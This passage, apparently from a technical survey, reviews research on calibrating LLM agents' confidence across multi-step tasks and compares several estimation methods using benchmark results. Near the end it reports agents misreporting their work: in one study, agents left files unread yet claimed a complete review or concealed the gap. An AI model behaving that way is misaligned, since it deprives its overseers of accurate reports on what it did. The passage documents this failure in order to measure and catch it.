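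The 90% is an average over questions, and it relies on the new question and the old ones being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An agent's steps break this assumption because each depends on the ones before it. The guarantee also covers only one prediction at a time. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) builds on the Bonferroni correction, which covers a sequence by adding up the error rates of its steps. Twenty steps with a 5% error rate each add up to 100%, so the correction guarantees nothing. To keep the total at 5%, each step's error rate must be 0.25%, which makes the sets larger, so the agent has to ask for help more often. The correction holds however the errors depend on one another, but it is stricter than necessary when they tend to occur together.

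Another option is to treat the whole run as the unit. *Learn then Bet* (2026), a paper on rules for intervening in an agent's work, assumes symmetry between complete runs of the same class. This allows the steps within a run to depend on one another, but past runs must still resemble future ones.

### Where an agent's uncertainty comes from

Statisticians distinguish between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. Lin and colleagues add three sources of uncertainty that appear when a model acts, and match each source to a response.

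| Source | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | An instruction has several valid readings | Ask the user to clarify |
| Missing knowledge | The model lacks a fact or has an outdated one | Look it up, or hand the task over |
| Unreliable tools or environment | Search results contradict each other | Repeat the query or check another source |
| Accumulated error | The agent misreads a file early on and builds on the mistake | Replan, roll back or intervene early |
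| Other agents | Several agents agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims, use an arbiter or keep dissenting views |

A single confidence figure does not show why an agent is uncertain. A coding agent might be 60% confident because the engineer could have meant either of two login pages, which reading more documentation won't resolve. It might also be 60% confident because it doesn't know the library, in which case asking her which page she meant won't help.

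The categories overlap in practice. An agent may save a guess in its notes and later retrieve it as a fact, which turns missing knowledge into accumulated error. An agent can also often reduce noise from a tool by querying it again, even when the noise seems irreducible at first.

Agreement between agents is easy to overrate. Suppose five agents each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and yes and no are correct equally often. If the agents' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time, and the other four agents add no information. Agents that run on the same model or read one another's messages will usually fall between these two cases.

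### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated whole

If the steps of a task succeed or fail independently, an agent's confidence in the whole task can be estimated by multiplying its confidence in each step. At 99% per step, this gives 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Lin and colleagues prove that without independence, the product can be wrong even when the confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated.

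Their proof uses an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time and has a stated confidence of 50%. Multiplying the two confidences gives the task a 25% chance of success. But suppose both steps work only if the agent has the current version of a manual, which it does half the time. The steps then succeed or fail together, and the task succeeds 50% of the time. If the first step instead needs the current version and the second needs the old one, the task never succeeds. The agent's confidence in each step is calibrated in both cases, so those figures alone don't show whether the task succeeds half the time or never.

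For two steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is 0 if they are independent and positive if they tend to succeed or fail together. If both steps succeed 90% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, the chance of joint success is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, not 0.81.

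If a task has two steps, each step might fail in 100 of 1,000 runs. If the steps are independent, both fail in about 10 runs, so 190 runs contain at least one failure. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in 55 runs, so the same 200 failures are concentrated in only 145 runs.

Estimating a task's success rate by multiplying the success rates of its steps can produce a large error when there are many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 12%. The task's actual success rate could be as high as 90%, if all the failures fall in the same runs, or as low as zero, if every run has at least one failure.

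Multiplication does work if each figure is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. In the example with correlation 0.5, the second step succeeds 95% of the time after a successful first step, so the chance that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. These conditional figures are hard to estimate. Earlier errors may not be visible in the agent's history, so its confidence in step 12 isn't conditional on steps 1 to 11 having gone well. Past runs also provide less data for later steps, because fewer runs reach those steps without a failure.

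Lin and colleagues stress that overconfidence at each step makes the product too high, while positive correlation makes it too low, and they found both effects in their experiments on agent traces. The two errors can cancel. If the agent in the 0.855 example states 92.5% for each step, the product is 0.856, which is almost exactly right. A principal who then corrects only the overconfidence will make the estimate for the whole task worse.

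Many agents can retry a failed step, so one failure doesn't always make the whole task fail. If any failure is fatal, a task with ten independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time. If the agent notices every failure and gets one more try at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the task succeeds 90% of the time. If it notices only half its failures, the task succeeds 57% of the time. An agent's ability to notice its failures can therefore matter as much as how rarely it fails, and confidence in the individual steps doesn't measure that ability.

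One way to restore the multiplication of step probabilities is to count a step as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards. Success on the task then means success at every step by definition. But nobody can observe whether a successful continuation exists while the agent is working, so this only moves the problem into the definition of a successful step.

Another way is to model the retries. Lin and colleagues describe a method by Tran-Truong and Le that treats the agent as moving at random between a few states until it reaches success or failure. Suppose a coding agent has two such states, editing and debugging. Editing finishes the task 70% of the time and otherwise leads to debugging, which leads back to editing half the time and to failure the other half. If E is the chance of eventual success from editing, then E = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 × E, so E is about 0.82. The chance from debugging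 is half that, or 0.41. The estimate can be updated whenever the agent changes state, but its accuracy depends on how well the states are chosen. The method also assumes that the agent is as likely to recover in the tenth round of debugging as in the first.

### Ways of combining step scores

Oh and colleagues give a general formulation that covers the whole exchange and not just the agent's side of it. At each turn, the agent takes an action based on the history so far, and then it receives an observation, such as a tool's output or a user's reply. If uncertainty is measured as entropy, the total for a task is

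uncertainty in the task and request + sum over turns of (uncertainty in the action + uncertainty in the observation)

They require a good measure to give successful runs lower total uncertainty, on average, than failed ones. This requirement is modest because it concerns only how well the measure separates successful runs from failed ones. A measure could meet it without providing a probability that a principal could compare with a threshold.

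Most existing methods leave the ambiguity of the request and the unpredictability of tools and users out of this sum, and combine only the scores for the agent's own actions. A five-step run, for example, might have confidences of 95%, 60%, 95%, 95% and 90%.

| Rule | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 46% | Steps are independent and any failure is fatal |
| Minimum | 60% | The weakest step decides the outcome |
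| Average | 87% | Every step matters equally and none is decisive |
| Last step | 90% | The final step reflects everything that went before |

The four rules give results ranging from 46% to 90% for the same five numbers, so a principal who would accept the work at 86% has to know which rule produced the figure. Averaging, in particular, nearly hides the 60% step, even if that step was a decision to delete a table. Some methods learn to give critical steps more weight, and Lin and colleagues cite SAUP as an early example.

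None of these rules accounts for the purpose of an action. A flight-booking agent that doesn't know the traveller's dates should start out uncertain, ask, and then become much less uncertain. Oh and colleagues argue that a good method must model this reduction as well as the spread of errors. In a small test on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, they found that an average of the action scores often predicted success little better than chance. In the telecom tasks, average uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of failed runs than near the end of successful ones.

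Their own sum doesn't fully solve this problem. Every term is zero or positive, so a clarifying question adds uncertainty and lowers the total only if it reduces the uncertainty of later turns by more than that. The terms for observations are also hard to estimate. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's own model to score how surprising the user's messages were, the scores differed markedly from those of the model playing the user.

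The terms for actions are also ambiguous, because the entropy is the same whether the agent has several good options or doesn't know what to do. If an agent could reasonably open any of four files next, its choice has high entropy even though nothing is wrong. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem.

### Learning the rule from whole trajectories

Holistic Trajectory Calibration learns from past runs how to combine the scores. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) record the probability of every token an agent writes during a task and summarise the record in 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes from step to step, how it fluctuates within a step, the first and last steps, and the number of steps and tokens. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of success. It learns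 the weights from runs marked as successes or failures. A reduced version sets many of the weights to zero, which helps when there are few runs to learn from.

The regression fits the outcome of the whole task, so it doesn't assume that steps are independent or that one failed step makes the task fail. The simple model also suits the small amount of data. With 100 to 400 runs on a set of factual questions, it had lower average error than larger neural networks and varied much less.

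The researchers tested the method on eight sets of tasks. Three contain factual questions, four contain harder problems in mathematics, science and other subjects, and the eighth, GAIA, contains assistant tasks that require planning and tools. The agents worked by writing Python code, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked their answers, agreeing with human experts on 90–95% of a sample. The table compares the reduced version with stated confidence and with the token probabilities of the last step, rescaled by a standard method called temperature scaling. Better results have a lower expected calibration error (ECE) and a higher AUROC.

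| Test set | Stated confidence (ECE / AUROC) | Last step, rescaled (ECE / AUROC) | Holistic Trajectory Calibration (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.121 / 0.655 | 0.071 / 0.698 | 0.068 / 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 / 0.593 | 0.139 / 0.610 | 0.102 / 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.656 / 0.614 | 0.436 / 0.628 | 0.031 / 0.644 |

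I would put more weight on the substantial improvement in discrimination on GPQA than on the fall in ECE on Humanity's Last Exam, although the fall in ECE looks like the biggest success.

On Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC rose only from 0.628 to 0.644. Temperature scaling, as usually defined, moves a confidence towards or away from 50% but never across it, so it can't correct an agent that is confident about questions it mostly gets wrong. A more flexible rescaling would probably have removed much of that calibration error too.

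A regression trained on one kind of task sometimes works on another. One trained on SimpleQA did slightly better on a second set of factual questions than a regression trained on that second set. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ranked successes above failures on Humanity's Last Exam as well as a regression trained on Humanity's Last Exam itself (an AUROC of 0.645 against 0.644), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.504 against 0.031). A principal who moves such a tool to new work should therefore expect to recalibrate it.

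The researchers also trained a general version on the other seven sets and applied it to GAIA, the test set closest to an agent's real work. Its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a regression trained on GAIA, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686. Its Brier score was 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. The method also requires token probabilities, and in this form it gives an estimate only after the run ends.

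### Acting on low confidence during the task

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use confidence to change what the agent does next. They want to prevent what they call a spiral of hallucination, in which an agent makes an early mistake, records it in its history and then treats it as fact. Their method has a fast process and a slow one, named System 1 and System 2 after Daniel Kahneman's terms for intuitive and deliberate thinking. It needs no training or access to token probabilities.

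In the fast process, the agent states a confidence and a short explanation with each action, and both stay in its history. A later step starts from "I opened this drawer but wasn't sure it was the right one" and not just from the fact that the drawer is open. The slow process starts when the stated confidence falls below a threshold, usually set between 0.8 and 1. The agent gets its explanation back with an instruction to address the concerns in it, and generates three new proposals. Each distinct action's score is the sum of the confidences of the proposals that chose it, divided by three.

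Suppose two of three proposals are to search the kitchen, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is to search the bedroom, with a confidence of 0.95. The kitchen scores 0.57 and the bedroom 0.32, so the agent prefers the kitchen even though the bedroom had the highest single confidence. If the best score is still below the threshold and the agent has used only its recent history, it loads the full history and reflects again. Two matching proposals out of three can score at most 0.67, so at these thresholds any disagreement triggers the second round.

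The main tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. ReAct, a standard agent that alternates reasoning and action, succeeded on 63.6% of the ALFWorld tasks and 29.3% of the WebShop tasks. The full method succeeded on 74.3% and 42.9%. Most of the gain came from reflection, the slow process, which alone reached 72.9% and 38.6%, while the fast process alone reached 65.7% and 31.4%. Some of the gain came from extra computation, since an agent that simply sampled several lines of reasoning and took the most common result reached 69.5% and 37.1%.

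The ALFWorld results also show how much the choice of combining rule matters.

| Rule | ReAct (ECE / AUROC) | Dual-process method (ECE / AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.306 / 0.913 | 0.174 / 0.968 |
| Average | 0.286 / 0.783 | 0.162 / 0.905 |
| Minimum | 0.255 / 0.667 | 0.093 / 0.791 |

For both agents, the minimum gives the best calibration and the last step gives the best discrimination. The last step's very high AUROC is probably because the agent has often seen by then whether the object is where it should be. The last step is therefore useful for choosing which finished runs to check, but it comes too late to stop a run that is going wrong.

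On DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the method scored 51.97 using Gemini 2.5 Pro, and an existing research agent using the same model scored 50.62. The difference is small, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the reports.

Reflection raised the agent's confidence in both successful and failed runs, but often by more in the failed ones. Zhang and colleagues call this "delusional confirmation", where the agent talks itself into a bad plan. They report that the method corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures on ALFWorld and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. Those figures match the overall gain of 10.7 points only if they are shares of all tasks, which would mean that reflection made about one task fail for every four it corrected. A principal should therefore not treat high confidence after reflection as independent confirmation.

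The threshold is also the same for every action, however hard a mistake would be to undo. Lin and colleagues instead use intervention advantage, the expected value of stepping in minus the expected value of letting the agent continue. It depends on timing as well as risk, since stepping in after an email has gone to the wrong person is too late.

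## Tests of whether agents can predict their own success

The simplest way to test how reliable an agent's confidence is is to ask it for a probability of success, let it do the task, and compare its estimate with the result. Researchers have done this with software repairs, short programs, customer-service tasks, factual questions and simulated housework. The agents' estimates were usually much higher than their actual success rates, and many agents' estimates barely distinguished the tasks they would complete from the ones they would fail.

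### How far the estimates exceed success

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. For each model, a separate agent running on that same model estimated the chance of success. The estimating agent could read the code but not change it or run the tests. Because the same model produced both the patch and the estimate, differences between estimates made at different times should reflect what the estimating agent had seen rather than its ability.

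The reviewers overestimated success after the work was done. The Gemini reviewer's estimates averaged 77% against a success rate of 22%, the Claude reviewer's averaged 61% against 27%, and the GPT reviewer's, mentioned in the first section, averaged 73% against 35%. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, but only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

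Using each model's overall success rate as the prediction for every patch, without reading any of them, would have given a better Brier score than any of the reviewers achieved. This method would have scored 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the best reviewing methods scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26 (lower is better). A principal would need some past outcomes to know the success rate.

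*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the same bias on much smaller jobs. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and had them attempt the problems separately. The prompt warned that wrongly predicting success could lead to "a very costly mistake". Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at ranking the problems by how likely they were to solve them. The researchers had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved a problem before making its prediction.

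Models seem to lower their estimates of success when tasks are harder, but not by enough. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared small and large models on command-line tasks, having them estimate their chance of success from the task description alone. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, every model's estimates fell by less than its success rate, and the two models' overestimates grew to 15 and 41 points.

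### Seeing the finished work

A reviewer who has seen a finished patch should judge its chance of success better than one who has seen only the request. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by also asking the agent for estimates before the work began, when it had only the task description and the original code.

| When the agent estimated | GPT-5.2-Codex (ECE / AUROC) | Gemini 3 Pro (ECE / AUROC) | Claude Opus 4.5 (ECE / AUROC) |
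|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.64 |
| After the work | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.55 |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 0.30 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.57 | 0.24 / 0.64 |

For all three models, estimates made beforehand distinguished successes from failures slightly better than those made after seeing the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this is because of anchoring, where a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention to how good it looks and away from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The agent that estimated beforehand gave it a 45% chance of success, because nobody could be sure of the exact setting name without an outside reference. The reviewer who saw the patch gave it 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

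The evidence for a real difference is weak. The 95% interval for Claude runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it, and the intervals for GPT overlap even more. If seeing the patch made no difference, three independent comparisons would still show a difference in the same direction a quarter of the time. The Gemini comparison adds little because Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, which left almost no room for ranking.

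Barkan and colleagues' results also count against a general rule that less information is better. In a further experiment, they had ten models attempt 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified and compared the models' estimates of success after the first tool call with those after submission. For four of the ten models, the later estimates were significantly better at distinguishing successes from failures. In both experiments, though, agents that had seen the finished work were often little better at judging it than agents that had hardly started.

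*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify actions they have already committed to, an explanation close to anchoring. All three methods tested in the paper produced confidence above the success rate. The paper recommends using these confidence scores to rank tasks, and treating them as probabilities only after rescaling. That advice is sound where the ranking is good, but the SWE-bench Pro reviewers ranked patches too poorly for it to help much.

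### Looking for bugs, and what rescaling shows

To make reviewers more critical, Kaddour and colleagues told some to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before estimating the probability that a patch would succeed. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave it 25%.

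This instruction produced the lowest calibration error for every model. It also reduced the share of failed patches that received an estimate of 70% or more, from 72% to 45%. Each review took about twice as much work and cost $0.52 instead of $0.23.

However, calibration error may fall because the reviewer found real faults and lowered its estimates for the broken patches, or because it lowered its estimates for every patch. The second change reduces the error whenever most patches fail. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing how far the estimates fell for sound and broken patches.

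| Model | Fall on sound patches | Fall on broken patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

The GPT reviewer marked down working and broken patches by nearly the same amount. The other two reviewers marked down broken patches more, as a principal would want, but neither difference is statistically significant.

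The rescaling result from the first section is the paper's most useful check because it supports the same conclusion without any new reviews. The error was 0.01 after rescaling, far below the 0.30 with the bug-finding instruction. So the instruction gave the engineer nothing she couldn't have gotten with less work from a record of past outcomes, and she couldn't have used either to identify which patches would work. The same test is worth applying to any technique that is claimed to improve an agent's calibration. If rescaling does as well and the AUROC hasn't changed, the technique has only shifted the average.

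Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't obviously solve the problem either. On 25 tasks, the GPT and Gemini reviewers were each overconfident about both models' patches. Both also rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, the GPT reviewer by 23 points and the Gemini reviewer by 19. This may be because GPT's patches were better, as they worked more often in the full set of 100, so the GPT reviewer's preference isn't clear evidence of favouritism.

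### Confidence during the work

If an agent's estimate of its chance of success fell when a run was going wrong, a person could stop the run early. To test whether estimates fall in this way, Kaddour and colleagues had an agent read the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run and estimate the chance of success.

| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% | Actual success | AUROC at the same points |
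|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 35% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 22% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 27% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs, a pattern the paper calls "cold feet". It fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and for Claude it fell slightly more in the successful ones, by 46 points against 38. A half-finished patch probably looks inadequate whether or not the agent will finish it properly. Stopping runs when Claude's estimate dropped would therefore have stopped successful runs at least as readily as failing ones. Gemini is a partial exception, because its estimates were better at distinguishing successful runs from failing ones from the halfway point on.

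The falling estimates also made GPT look better calibrated, with its error dropping from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints. Its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so the estimates had moved closer to the success rate without getting better at separating successes from failures.

Barkan and colleagues saw confidence move the other way. They allowed each model 70 tool calls per repair and asked it to estimate its chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Of the ten models, only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first and then fell below where it started. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap between the two widened and then closed. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than those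 that didn't, although the researchers had expected them to.

Differences between the experiments could explain the contradiction. Kaddour and colleagues told a second agent to look for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. The models and repairs also differed. A principal therefore can't tell what a rise or fall in an agent's confidence means without outcomes from the same model, prompt and kind of task.

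### Confidence compared with the step number

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), a metric for estimates that an agent makes during a run. The evaluator records the agent's stated chance of success at each checkpoint, and every step can be a checkpoint. They then pair each estimate with the final outcome of its run and calculate the ordinary expected calibration error over all the pairs, as if each checkpoint were a separate task. Because a run with 40 checkpoints counts ten times as much as a run with four, Lin and colleagues also report a version that weights all runs equally.

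Pooling the checkpoints can hide large errors. Suppose 100 runs each have an early checkpoint. Soon after it, 50 of them finish successfully, and the other 50 reach a late checkpoint, after which 20 succeed. The agent states 60% every time. It is underconfident at the early checkpoint, where 70% of the runs eventually succeed, and overconfident at the late one, where only 40% do. But 90 of the 150 checkpoints, or 60%, belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero.

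For this reason, Lin and colleagues also report the signed gap, which is the average stated confidence at a given stage minus the success rate of the runs that reached that stage. They tested four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps per question. The other two did ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps per task.

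| Model and task | Early gap | Late gap | Which ranked runs better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −10 points | +29 points | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +25 points | +61 points | Stated confidence |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −12 points | +42 points | Step number |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30 points | +83 points | Step number |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, when a principal would most need a warning. The late figure for Gemini is based on only 13 checkpoints. For Qwen2.5-32B, early underconfidence and late overconfidence partly cancelled in the pooled score of 0.125. Rescaling lowered that score to 0.028 but barely changed the late overconfidence, because it applied the same curve to every step and so couldn't raise early estimates while lowering late ones.

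Part of the late gap arises because successful runs tend to finish early, which lowers the success rate among the remaining runs even if the agent's confidence never changes. This is still a calibration error, because the agent could count its steps and lower its estimate, but a growing gap doesn't necessarily mean growing confidence. Barkan and colleagues avoided this effect by carrying each finished run's last estimate forward, so they compared the same tasks at every step.

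The last column of the table compares stated confidence with a simple baseline that predicts success from the step number alone, using a curve fitted to past runs. On ALFWorld, the baseline had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen3.5-9B's runs, compared with 0.533 for the model's own confidence. The baseline does well there because failing runs use up the whole step budget. Qwen3.5-9B took about 16 steps on the easiest type of task, with 97% success, and about 46 steps on the hardest, with 14% success. On HotpotQA, most runs were about the same length, so the step number was less useful for predicting success, and Gemini's confidence did better.

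Llama's confidence had an AUROC of 0.293, which means that failed runs usually had the higher confidence. Pooling checkpoints from different steps may explain part of this result. The gaps imply that Llama's average confidence rose from about 60% early in the run to at least 83% late in the run, and the late checkpoints come mostly from failures. Confidence that rises with every step can score below 0.5 in such a pool even if it ranks the runs correctly at each step. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) makes the general point that a pooled score reflects how far along a run is and how hard its task is, as well as foresight. Comparing runs at the same step would remove the effect of depth.

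Lin and colleagues could also locate each run's first mistake in ALFWorld, because it comes with a planner that calculates how far the agent is from the goal. Among runs with a mistake, the first came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, both models stated a confidence above 84% in their action. The agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake in about six runs out of ten, but no more than one in ten of the runs with a mistake succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps the agents used to recover from the mistake. A warning given only once a run looks hopeless is therefore too late to save it.

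These results suggest that a principal should compare an agent's confidence with a step counter before relying on the confidence. They come from one frontier model on short tasks and three smaller open models, so they don't show that agents' confidence is generally worse than a step counter at predicting success.

### Which jobs an overconfident agent accepts

If an agent can turn down work, its own overconfidence affects which tasks get delegated to it. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models nine contracts in sequence, each for one short Python problem. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one, and it could see the results of its earlier contracts. The models could solve only half of the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50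 per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 accepted nearly as many contracts at the end as at the start, and its profit stayed around zero. Its average estimate barely changed, although it failed about half the contracts it accepted and had been instructed to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose.

Sonnet 3.5 already ranked problems by whether it could solve them better than chance, and this ability had not improved, but it had been accepting so many problems that the ranking made little difference. Suppose an agent accepts only the half of the contracts it rates highest, and 65% of those succeed. It earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or $0.15 per contract offered. With the same ability to rank contracts, it would earn nothing if it accepted them all.

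The poor decisions came from the estimates, not from how the models used them. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Given those estimates, their choices were close to rational, though somewhat cautious. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent maximizing average profit should accept any contract with an estimate above 50%. An agent that requires 70% is acting as if losing a dollar matters 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as much as gaining one. This caution offset part of the overconfidence, which is why a small fall in Sonnet 3.5's estimates greatly reduced the number of contracts it accepted.

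A principal who lets an agent decide when to proceed could require a higher stated confidence than the payoffs alone would justify, and set that threshold from past outcomes. This works only if the agent tends to be more confident on tasks it will complete than on tasks it will fail. The contracts may have made those tasks easier to tell apart than they would be in practice, because Barkan and colleagues used only problems that all the original models solved or all of them failed.

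### Alternatives to asking the agent, and their cost

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three families of methods for estimating confidence on the same runs. One uses token probabilities, one asks the model to assess its own transcript, and one repeats the task and measures how well the runs agree. They tested five models, ranging from Qwen2.5-7B to MiniMax-M3, on four sets of tasks in which an agent calls tools over several turns: one from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. None of the models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

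| Method | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement of actions | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement of final messages | Three more runs | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement of outcomes, judged by a second model | Three more runs and three short calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

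Self-assessment seems the most efficient method, since it came within 0.014 of the best average with only one call. But for each model and set of tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan used the best-scoring variant in each family, which a principal could not have picked in advance. This inflates the average for token probabilities most, because that family had at least a dozen variants. On the τ²-bench tasks, the best single way of combining token probabilities across turns averaged only 0.53. The second model's judgement of outcomes had just one variant, so its score of 0.686 was not inflated this way.

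No method worked everywhere. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the probability of the agent's wording had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all turns and 0.228 when taken from the first turn. Another method asked the models whether their run had succeeded and used the probability of the answer "True". Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on the Berkeley tasks but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks. Success rates don't explain the variation, since Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 each completed 74% of the airline tasks, but self-assessment had an AUROC of 0.36 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for MiniMax-M3.

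Comparing outcomes worked best on the airline tasks, where it reached 0.868 for Qwen3.5-9B. It fell to 0.342 on the telecom tasks for GPT-4o-mini, which completed only 11% of them. The judge was therefore mostly comparing one failure with another, and agreement between two failures isn't evidence that either attempt succeeded.

The table also understates the cost of repeating the work. Three extra runs roughly quadruple the cost of the task, and repeating a run is safe only in a sandbox, since each run outside one could book another flight. Bouchard and Chauhan tried a cheaper method on the airline tasks, keeping the transcript fixed and resampling only GPT-4o-mini's next action. Its AUROC was at most 0.588, so most of the useful signal seems to come from running the task to the end.

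The airline set has only 50 tasks, and the typical 95% interval in the study extends about 0.10 either side of the estimate. The ranking of the methods could easily change with more data. The large differences in results between models and tasks are better established, so a principal has to test a method on the agent and the work in question before relying on it.

### Models released since mid-2026

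As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of Kaddour and colleagues' test on models released since mid-2026. The closest substitute is in an appendix to *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of whether agents can manage their own time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each rebuilt programs from a compiled version and its documentation, then scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the hidden tests.

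Sol consistently overrated its work, estimating scores in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Both models recognised that their attempts to rebuild the PHP language had gone badly, but still estimated about 70% when the true scores were 7% and 14.5%.

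Opus 5 underrates its work, but this may not mean it is better at judging that work. In an earlier round, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 often scored themselves near 80% and overrated their work by an average of 20 points. If Claude models give similar scores however well they do, a more capable one will look underconfident because its work has improved. This is only a possibility, since the two rounds worded the question differently, and it doesn't fit the results for Sol. The self-scores estimate the share of tests passed rather than the probability of success, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for software repairs.

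In the same study, one model's estimate was right by luck. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both predicted that most of these jobs would take about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average and so looked well calibrated, while GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, having overestimated by a factor of four.

Other recent research tests what agents report about their work instead of how they rate it. The Tara Research Team (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, eight of them proprietary frontier models, to review every file in a set. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap in its final response, so more than half of all reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8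 times the rate of agents that had read everything. A principal can catch this failure by checking the final response against the record of which files the agent opened, without having to judge the review itself.

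## What training does to an agent's stated confidence

The agents in these tests mostly overestimated their chances of success, which may be partly because of how developers train them. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, the developer then adjusts the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of responses that score well. What it learns about expressing doubt therefore depends on whether the scoring rewards or penalizes doubt.

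### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument that common scoring methods produce confident errors. DeepSeek-V3, asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, gave three different wrong dates.

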